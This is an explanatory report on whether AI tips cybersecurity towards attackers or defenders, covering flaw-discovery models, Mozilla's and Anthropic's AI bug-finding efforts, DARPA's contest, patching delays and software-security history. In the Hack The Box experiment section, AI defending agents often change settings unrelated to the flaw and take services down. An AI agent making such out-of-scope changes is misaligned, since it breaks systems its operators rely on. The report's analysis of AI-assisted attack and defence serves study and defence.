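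Even if code never changes, searchers may not find all its flaws in any useful time. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, assume that the rate of discovery falls in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching. The total number of discoveries levels off if α is above 1, but keeps growing for as long as the formula holds if α is below 1. More creative searchers have a lower α. An AI that is fast but not especially creative could therefore help developers by finding all the flaws it can before a program's release, while a more creative one could keep finding flaws for defenders to fix and attackers to exploit for years.

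### Arguments on each side

Counting flaws leaves out much of what happens in an attack. In the 2025 review, Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The review does not judge which side is right, but asks how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument. AI hardly affects some of them, such as the point that most hacking is illegal. It could affect these considerably:

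| Argument | Favours | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems | Defence | Small organisations could configure theirs as well as large companies do |
| Defenders can watch their networks | Defence | AI can examine records that people have no time to read, but attackers may fool it |
| Defenders choose their computing power | Defence | An intruder may have to use a smaller model, because heavy computing or large data transfers could reveal it |
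| Attacks take time | Defence | AI shortens the preparation, unless one slow stage holds up the rest |
| Attackers choose their targets | Offence | AI could harden the easiest targets, but it also creates more systems to attack |
| Defenders need reliable systems | Offence | AI could test patches faster, but a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Offence | Waiting for approval costs more when everything else is faster |
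| Many systems share a weakness | Offence | An AI that writes much of the world's code could repeat one mistake everywhere, though developers could tell it to vary its designs |

Two other arguments in the review are that an attacker must get past all the defences and that an attacker needs only one success. Both are true, though they sound contradictory, because each campaign usually has to get through a chain of defences but the attacker can run many campaigns.

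In the earlier example, four layers together let through one attempt in sixteen, so an attacker who can try 100 times at no risk has a 99.8% chance of getting through at least once. If defenders have a 10% chance after each failed attempt of tracing the attacker and shutting down the operation for good, the attacker's overall chance falls to 40%, even with unlimited attempts. But if AI makes the attacker good enough to pass each layer 90% of the time, the chance rises to 95%. A long chain therefore protects well against attackers who leave traces, unless they are much better than the defenders at every step.

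Lohn and Jackson find a similar tension in phishing. Sending more messages increases the chance that somebody clicks, but also the chance that somebody reports the campaign. They estimate that, without AI, an attacker does best by sending 26 messages, with a 28% chance of getting in undetected. If AI makes each message as persuasive as one a skilled person has tailored to the victim, nine messages give an 84% chance. If automated filters also improve, and catch 25% of messages instead of 1%, the chance falls back to 28%. They admit that 25% may be optimistic, and they assume that one report lets defenders find all the other messages.

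### How defenders can slow an attacker down

Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a CSET policy brief, points out that defenders can build delays into their systems. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords, slow down suspicious connections, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. Such delays weaken the LessWrong practitioner's argument about speed, which assumes that a faster attacker gets through every barrier proportionally faster.

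An attacker cannot shorten such a delay by thinking faster. At one gigabyte per second, an attacker can copy 10 terabytes of data in under three hours. If the owner limits transfers to 10 megabytes per second, the same theft takes nearly twelve days, long enough that even a slow security team might notice. Defenders gain this advantage even if their AI is no better than the attacker's.

This advantage applies only to systems the defender controls. An attacker can search a copy of open-source software for flaws on its own computers, where nobody can slow it down, and have an exploit ready before it attacks. It might also find a flaw in the mechanism that imposes delays, or persuade the person who approves requests. Delays also affect legitimate users, and a hospital cannot make its doctors wait for permission in an emergency.

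Lohn therefore argues that defenders will gain more than attackers if AI can do their routine work reliably and they can keep up with newly discovered flaws and methods of attack. Reliability matters more to defenders because a bad patch may bring down the system it was meant to protect, while attackers can usually tolerate mistakes. Lohn wants funding, benchmarks and news coverage to reward AI developers more for reliability and less for novelty. The brief also recommends funding for *live patching*, which installs a fix without restarting the machine, and for proofs that parts of a system are secure. A barrier proved secure would limit even a superhuman attacker if the proof's assumptions hold.

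### The order in which each side benefits

If attackers gain first and defenders later, the length of the interval matters. In October 2025 Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron described four overlapping phases of AI-assisted defence in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*:

- AI helps vulnerability researchers do more, and lets less skilled people do some of their work.
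- Organisations turn this research into a routine operation, which the three writers call "VulnOps".
- Software companies find and repair flaws automatically before they release a program.
- Organisations find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker.

In terms of the simple model, the first two phases increase the share of flaws that defenders find. Automatic repair before release reduces the number of flaws that reach users. Only the last phase does much to address fixes that nobody installs, and it is the most legally and technically difficult. A customer's own patch might be wrong or incompatible with other software, and it is unclear who would be liable. Attackers, meanwhile, can use better flaw-finding tools as soon as they have them. Schneier, Adkins and Evron fear that AI could shift the advantage completely to attackers, but they call all of this speculation.

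The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. Caleb Withers describes almost the reverse order in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. Withers finds that AI has historically helped defenders respond to new threats on a large scale, but that more autonomous systems could shift the advantage towards attackers. The two accounts are compatible if older defensive AI, such as spam filters, came before the phase in which AI helps attackers most.

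Defenders may be able to avoid the worst of that phase. Suppose both sides start by finding 10% of a program's 100 flaws, so that 9 are open. If they improve together, the number rises to 25 before it falls. If defenders get a better model first and reach 90% while attackers are still at 10%, only one flaw is open. When attackers also reach 90%, the number returns to 9 without having reached 25. In this calculation, a head start helps only if defenders install their fixes before it ends. Bengio and colleagues similarly think the future balance depends partly on choices, including who gets access to models.

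### Measurements that could settle the question

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker, the target and the code.

| Question | Assumption that favours attackers | Assumption that favours defenders | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much better is the attacker? | It recognises flaws that defenders' tools cannot | Both sides have similar models | How many serious flaws a new model finds after an older one has finished |
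| How much do discoveries overlap? | Very little | Almost completely | The share of one tool's discoveries that another tool also makes |
| How long is the chain? | One flaw gives full control | Many steps, with a risk of detection at each | Success and detection rates for each step |
| Is the code fixed or growing? | Developers add flaws faster than they remove them | They remove flaws faster than they add them | New flaws compared with fixes that users have installed |

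Yudkowsky's argument relies mainly on the attacker being vastly superior, which would make the other questions matter less. The practitioner in the LessWrong discussion assumes an attacker no better than people but much faster, and thinks one foothold usually leads to full control. Buterin assumes that attackers and defenders have roughly equal tools, that developers check new code before release, and that the remaining flaws would not let an attacker take over anything vital.

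Researchers could estimate overlap by giving two tools the same program. Suppose one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. If the discoveries are independent, the program has about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 flaws, of which the tools have found 80 between them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both tools tend to find the same easy flaws. A later search by a much stronger model would help reveal the error.

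A more direct test of Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction would give attackers and defenders the same model and increase both budgets in steps, perhaps tenfold each time. The defenders' fixes would have to work on the test machines without breaking anything, and after each round researchers would count the flaws that attackers could still exploit there. If the number rose and then fell, they would know roughly where the turning point was. They should repeat the test while developers add code at a realistic rate, since a program that never changes favours the defender.

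Records already exist for some of the other quantities. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 4,000 reproducible vulnerabilities in open-source software to study how quickly people discover and patch flaws. Such records cover the writing of patches better than their installation on users' machines. The number of reported attacks is a much poorer guide to the balance between attackers and defenders, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, it can rise simply because defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

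## What AI has done so far for finding and fixing software flaws

Since early 2026, AI systems have been finding serious flaws in widely used software faster than most organisations can fix them. A few organisations have kept up, and their experience helps show what holds the others back.

### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used to fix about 20 security bugs a month. The monthly number ranged from 17 to 31 in 2025, then rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to figures the software developer Simon Willison read off Mozilla's chart.

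Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers used AI to find flaws in Firefox. They had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and point out flaws, but the models raised too many false alarms. The engineers then built a harness in which the model writes a test that should trigger the suspected bug and runs it. If Firefox does not misbehave, the suspected bug is not passed on to engineers. Many copies run at once, each searching one file, and engineers remove duplicate reports and fix the remaining bugs.

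The results depended heavily on the model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and a later one with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Of the other 152 fixes in April, 41 came from outside reports and 111 from Mozilla's own searches, about a third of which also used Mythos.

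"High severity" means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, not that anyone has a working exploit. Mozilla does not usually try to build one. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker normally has to combine several bugs to take over the browser. The logs also show Mythos repeatedly trying one way out of the sandbox that Mozilla had already closed. After researchers reported several escapes of that type, Mozilla had changed the design to rule them out instead of fixing them one by one. This defence held against Mythos, although the LessWrong practitioner expected most layers to fail against a determined attacker.

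The mathematical models leave open how many serious flaws remain for a stronger AI model to find after a weaker one has searched. In Firefox, where the number of fixes rose from 22 to 271, there were evidently a great many. However, Mozilla built its harness between the two searches, so the stronger model may not account for the whole increase.

Mozilla is optimistic, partly because it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's fear of an attacker who sees kinds of flaw that nobody else can, but only for attackers about as capable as Mythos. Mozilla also argues that a program has a finite number of defects, so defenders can eventually find them all. That holds only if developers add flaws more slowly than they remove them, and Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand.

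More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort. Mozilla also owns the browser, employs a security team and sends updates directly to its users. Few of the projects Anthropic has searched have all these advantages.

### Glasswing's queue

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that organisations with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. Outsiders cannot check most of these results, because companies tend to fix their own software without publishing details.

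They can follow the other half of the project, in which Anthropic searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

After a model finds a candidate flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. Anthropic also sends some reports without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The table shows progress on two dates. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and most of the earlier ones come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*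 (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day during that period, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to deal with the reports they already have. The situation is probably somewhat better than this, because many reports are recent, some fixes go unannounced, and 3,225 of the reports had no outside check and may include false alarms.

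Findings also queue inside Anthropic's own process. By November the security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

Critics think even these figures overstate the project's success. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Aisle's system, for instance, had found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL announced in January, three months before Glasswing began. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September.

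Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's and found that the 217 are only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed". The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. By that measure, maintainers made much more progress in the autumn. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noted 421 such patches in early September, so maintainers added 208 in about two months. That is still few compared with the nearly 12,000 new candidates from the same period. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject.

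VulnCheck also reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally be a sign that the project works, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers use them.

More worryingly, VulnCheck reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. It attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are waiting. If so, different searchers' findings often overlap, which helps defenders who fix flaws promptly. But an attacker with similar tools could then also find many of the flaws whose reports are still waiting.

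### The people who receive the reports

The security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. As Cornelißen points out, they had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and "valid" includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers may judge findings quite differently. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, have published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated for severity, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

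Each wrong report takes up a maintainer's time, and projects often have very few maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. One person does nearly all the work on Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on many computers. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly.

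Others have restricted which bug reports they accept. The curl project stopped paying for them in January, and HackerOne, the largest platform for bug rewards, suspended new submissions to its open-source programme in April. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

Organisations that repair their own code patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used a weaker model than Mythos to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 over several months. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses not having to coordinate with volunteers.

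Money can also help. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a project called Lightwell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports more than 400 repairs to Java libraries between June and October. But fixing somebody else's code also takes trust. An Amazon engineer told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that the tricky part is working with the existing project after a fix has been written and tested.

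### Patches written by AI

If there are too few people to write patches, AI could write more of them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested this in August 2025. Seven finalist teams each built a system that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers inserted 70 flaws into 54 million lines of real C and Java code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

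The 77% is the total for all seven teams, so the best single system may have found fewer flaws, although Bengio and colleagues describe the figure as one system's score. Elsewhere DARPA gives 86% found and 68% patched, which seem to be the same 54 and 43 flaws divided by 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. On either count, the systems patched four fifths of the flaws they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

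The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. With so few cases, the difference could partly be chance, but it matters because much old and important software is written in C. The results also suggest that performance on planted flaws may be a poor guide to how well AI repairs real ones.

The finalists later searched widely used software for extra prize money and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For that prize, DARPA also tracked how the teams dealt with each project's maintainers, who had no part in the main contest.

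### Fixes that keep the service running

In a real organisation, a patch also has to leave the system working. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured how much this requirement matters by having AI agents attack and defend at the same time. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders started with full control of their machines, while the attackers knew only their target's address.

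| Goal | Successes in 46 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: get into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patch at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patch a flaw and keep the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: do both and keep every attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders did almost twice as well as the attackers by the simplest measure, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This advantage disappeared when the defenders also had to keep the service running. Of the 25 defending agents that patched something, 14 failed to keep the service fully available. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

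This does not establish that attack and defence are equally hard. With only 46 attempts, the true success rate for attackers could be anywhere from 14 percentage points lower to 22 points higher than for defenders who keep the service up. The first two goals are also not really comparable, since a defender can patch one flaw and an attacker can still take over the machine through another.

The percentages are little evidence of what the agents of late 2026 can do. The agents tested ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, and people had to step in when the agents got stuck. Fifteen minutes was also too short for most attacks to get past the first foothold, and only one team took complete control of its opponent's machine. Outside the experiment, attackers have weeks, and defenders look after thousands of machines, some of which they may not know about.

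The drop from 54.3% to 23.9% is more likely to carry over, though perhaps not at the same size, because, as Lohn argues, defenders can tolerate fewer mistakes than attackers can. Better models should break fewer things, but defenders will still have to test each change before relying on it, which takes time.

### From the patch to the machine

Once a patch is published, attackers race to exploit the flaw before people install the fix. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, cites Google's estimate that attackers exploited flaws an average of 63 days after disclosure in 2018 and now exploit them an average of seven days before disclosure. CERT-EU concludes that exploitation typically happens before a patch exists.

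The average time to exploitation can be negative even when prompt patching would protect people from most of the flaws counted. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch is released, a second 10 days after and a third 29 days after. The average is minus seven days, yet installing patches promptly would have protected people from two of the three. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, because they have no time to exploitation. Still, the figure does show that attackers are much faster than they were, and that patching alone cannot stop some of them.

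Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install a patch, according to CERT-EU, because they have to test it, introduce it in stages and be ready to undo it. Sometimes the patch has not reached them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a program's main code but not to the released versions that people run. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find, but now it is very easy. Anyone can look for them, and an attacker who finds one can read the fix in the main code to see where the flaw is.

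Many organisations are even slower to install patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and have few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

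Such neglect can be a reasonable gamble for a company while skilled attackers are scarce, especially since much of the harm from a breach falls on customers whose data leaks. These companies tend to raise their security spending only after an attack. AI makes the gamble worse. It also helps attackers produce exploits sooner, so a company that only caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow.

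However, faster patching would leave many attacks unaffected. Google's security firm Mandiant, cited by CERT-EU, found that exploits were the first step in 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. They were the most common way in, but about two thirds of the intrusions began differently, for example with a stolen password or a deceived employee.

### Two official assessments

The US National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because attackers' work is easier to speed up. With AI, attackers can find a flaw, write an exploit and deceive an employee in fewer, shorter steps. Defenders have to watch many systems, check whether alarms are real, coordinate several teams and avoid breaking anything. A faster model shortens these tasks much less because they depend on other people and machines.

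This is expert judgement more than measurement. The National Academies published it as a "rapid expert consultation", which includes no formal findings or recommendations, and they say there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) also expect attackers to benefit first. The evidence from Glasswing and the contest fits the reasoning, since in both, defenders did well at the part that needs only a model and a computer, and worse at the rest.

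The National Academies are more hopeful about the longer term. They describe AI systems that continuously search for flaws, install patches and look for intruders, using one up-to-date picture of an organisation's network. A defender can give its AI that picture, whereas an attacker has to piece it together from outside. The National Academies say the controls that Schneier calls futile, such as limiting who can use the best models, may gain some time but are unlikely to last as capable models spread.

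CERT-EU sees the same imbalance but puts more weight on how quickly defenders adopt AI. Its staff used publicly available models to build agents that test a program for flaws, confirm them and propose patches. The agents found exploitable flaws in software good enough for everyday use. CERT-EU assumes that well-equipped attackers can build similar agents, or already have.

CERT-EU's advice is mostly old. Organisations should disconnect services that do not need to be on the internet and fix critical flaws in the rest within days. If they cannot fix a flaw that quickly, they should block attacks on it another way, for example with a firewall rule that rejects malicious requests before they reach the flawed program. CERT-EU attributes the flood of discoveries to decades in which software companies neglected security. Working through these flaws will be painful, but each fix is permanent.

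### Where the bottleneck is now

Finding flaws is no longer the main obstacle for most defenders. Anthropic says this of its own project, and its critics' figures suggest the same. The main obstacle now depends on the organisation. Mozilla could make its software safer almost as soon as it got better at finding flaws, because it had the staff to write hundreds of fixes and could deliver them directly to users. Small open-source projects lack the people to check reports and write patches, though AI can probably relieve much of that shortage if maintainers come to trust its work. For a company with old software and no security team, the hard part is installing patches that already exist.

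Of these problems, AI has done the least to solve slow installation. Suppose maintainers take two weeks to patch a flaw, the average that Anthropic gives, and a company takes another 45 days to install the patch, the middle of CERT-EU's range. The flaw then stays open on the company's machines for 59 days after it is reported. If AI wrote the patch in 45 minutes, as in DARPA's contest, the total would fall only to about 45 days, and attackers could study the patch throughout that time. Halving the installation time would save more days than writing the patch instantly, and a firewall rule that worked within hours of the patch's release would save even more.

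The evidence on installation is also the weakest. Anthropic's count stops when maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic cautions that a release does not mean the fix has been widely installed. Nobody has published how many machines now run the repaired versions. The claim that installation is the main bottleneck therefore rests on business surveys and industry averages, some of which predate Mythos. Those figures could overstate or understate the current problem, because some suppliers now release patches much faster, but the people who install them have many more to install.

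## What the history of software security shows

Slow patching is much older than AI, and people on both sides of the debate can cite real cases from the past. Buterin extrapolates a long decline in bugs to a future in which attackers find almost nothing. *Security Mindset*, an essay by somebody who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, comes close to the opposite view, that the industry still cannot produce secure software after decades of experience.

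### Worms and late patches

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help from a user. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm that disrupted the internet. It guessed weak passwords, used a debugging feature that administrators had left on in mail software, and exploited a *buffer overflow*, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. It reached perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

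Programmers have therefore had a famous example of the danger of buffer overflows since 1988, but knowing about the mistake did not stop them from making it. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues sorted the flaws that people had found in Firefox between 2011 and 2020, and buffer overflows were still the most common type.

The best-known worms of the next three decades attacked Microsoft's software. Each time, the company had already released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited.

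| Worm | Patch released | Worm appeared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 2001 | July 2001 | About a month |
| Slammer | July 2002 | January 2003 | Six months |
| Blaster | July 2003 | August 2003 | 26 days |
| WannaCry | March 2017 | May 2017 | 59 days |
| NotPetya | March 2017 | June 2017 | 105 days |

Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, so an administrator who waited for signs of trouble before patching would have been too late.

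Microsoft changed its practice during the first three outbreaks. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The company then halted work on Windows for weeks while thousands of developers reviewed old code, and later required security checks at every stage of development. In 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default to reject connections the user's machine had not requested.

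*Cybersecurity and AI* names firewalls in PCs and at internet providers as one of the main reasons worms like Conficker, which appeared in 2008, are no longer common. A firewall can stop a worm even if the machine is unpatched, and because Microsoft had switched it on, the owner did not have to do anything. Windows still had plenty of flaws, but Microsoft had closed the route by which worms reached them, and attackers turned increasingly to emails and web pages. It took a series of disasters to bring about this change, but it went further than the response Peterson and colleagues expect after a disaster, which is more money for the usual methods.

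The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks showed how many computers were still unprotected in 2017. Both used an exploit that had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published. WannaCry encrypted files, demanded a ransom and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The NSA was among the world's most capable attackers, but its exploit did not work on machines with Microsoft's patch.

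NotPetya was harder to stop. It arrived in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used the NSA's exploit, but it also collected passwords from each infected machine, which let it spread to patched ones. *Cybersecurity and AI* puts the damage at over $10 billion. Prompt patching would have prevented most of WannaCry's spread but only some of NotPetya's. NotPetya also shows a risk of relying on automatic updates to fix slow patching, since an attacker who takes over a supplier can use its updates to reach every customer.

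Patching flaws quickly may also prevent a smaller share of attacks than it used to. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an assessment by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The alliance found that attackers first exploited the majority of 2023's most-used flaws as zero-days, before a patch was available, compared with less than half in 2022. Attackers still had the most success in the two years after a flaw's publication, and less as people patched or replaced more systems.

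### Blocking attacks and removing their causes

In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker types a small program where a website expects ordinary text, such as the details of an order. If the site later displays the text unaltered, the program runs in the browser of anyone who views the page and can act on the site as that person.

For years, many developers tried to filter out known bad inputs. *Security Mindset* describes an organisation that was tested annually, with the same flaw reported every time. The developers extended their filter to catch the latest attack, and a year later a slightly different one got through. The proper fix is *output encoding*, in which the site converts characters such as "<" into codes that make the browser display them instead of running them. Rewording the attack then achieves nothing, because the browser no longer treats a visitor's text as a program.

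The essay still supports making such lists, because the industry needed many failed filters to learn what a correct fix looked like. Alignment researchers may not get as many attempts if the first serious failure is fatal. The same worry applies to defenders facing a new kind of attack from a much more capable AI.

Fuzzing, which feeds programs odd inputs, is a closer parallel to AI bug-finding because attackers and defenders can use the same tools, many of them free. Google runs fuzzers continuously on hundreds of important open-source projects. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) says that fuzzing and similar methods have made products across the industry much stronger. But it also says that much code goes untested because teams need constant pressure to run fuzzers and fix what they find, and that people have found vulnerabilities even in extensively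 fuzzed code.

So a shared tool helped defenders, but it did not give them the final victory that Buterin expects from AI. Defenders used it to remove many of the flaws it could detect, but people with better methods could still find others. AI bug-finders may detect a much larger share of flaws.

Google has had more success with *memory safety*, a property of some programming languages that stops a program from using memory it should not, which rules out buffer overflows and many related flaws. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, while leaving most of the old code in place. The team particularly favoured Rust, which can replace C and C++ in the parts of the system that need close control of the hardware.

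According to Google, this works because the number of flaws in unchanged code falls exponentially as people find and fix them. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the share still present after *t* years is e^(−t/λ). Google used an average of 2.5 years in a simulation, which means new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Most of the benefit therefore comes from writing new code safely, and the benefit of rewriting old code shrinks as the code ages.

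The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019. Google estimated 36 for 2024 by extrapolating from the 27 found by September. Dividing each number by its share of all Android flaws gives the rest of the table.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all flaws | 76% | 24% |
| All flaws | About 293 | About 150 |
| Other flaws | About 70 | About 114 |

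The total roughly halved in five years, a large improvement for a growing system, but flaws of other kinds rose by about 60%. A safe language does little to prevent many of these, such as a missing check on who may read a file.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had longer to search the older code, but even if five more flaws had escaped notice, the density in Rust would still be more than 800 times lower. Google fixed the flaw before release, and a hardened memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway.

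Android still has flaws. Its October 2026 updates fixed 25 vulnerabilities, one of them critical (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*). Phones are easier to keep up to date than most machines. RAND, an American research institute, found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Even so, about 42% of Android phones no longer receive security updates, according to ARY News (2026, *42% of Android phones now vulnerable to malware, report warns*).

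### Whether flaws run out

If people keep finding and fixing flaws in a program, new discoveries should eventually become rare. Rescorla tested this in the mid-2000s in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, using a US government index of vulnerabilities. Rescorla dated each flaw by the earliest version of a program known to contain it, then checked whether discoveries became less frequent as programs aged.

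The rate at which flaws were discovered did not clearly fall over time in any of the four operating systems examined, which were versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. When flaws were grouped by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. Pooling all 1,391 datable flaws produced a downward curve, but it exaggerates the decline because programs released late in the study had not been out long enough for old flaws to be found in them. Even on that curve, half the flaws would remain undiscovered after about 2.8 years.

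Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion. Publishing a flaw together with its patch lets attackers exploit everyone who is slow to install the patch. Let C_pub be the cost of those attacks, C_priv the cost of secret attacks by somebody who finds the flaw before its publication, and *p* the chance that such an attacker would find it if the discoverer kept quiet. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

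p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p* has to exceed 80%. Rescorla thought it was usually far lower, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and recovery.

AI raises *p*, since anyone with a similar model can search the same code. The sudden rise in duplicates among Anthropic's findings suggests this is already happening. A defender who leaves a flaw alone can no longer assume that nobody else will find it. But C_pub also matters, and flooding slow organisations with patches they do not install could still do harm.

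In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* reported a more hopeful result, using more careful data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced each of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years to the version that introduced it. The first version they studied, from May 1998, already contained 87 of them. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, too large a drop to be due to chance.

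Ozment and Schechter fitted a model to the dates, which suggested that people had found about 68% of the original flaws. That would leave roughly 42. Half of the flaws found had lasted at least 2.6 years, so progress was slow. OpenBSD is also close to a best case. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, and reports would fall if searchers lost interest, even if the software were no safer.

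OpenSSL, the encryption library, shows that a low count of reported vulnerabilities can be misleading. In 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in it that could expose websites' secret keys. By the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. Earlier reports had been scarce largely because people had put too little effort into looking. The later effort did not find every flaw either, as Aisle's AI system had found another dozen by January 2026.

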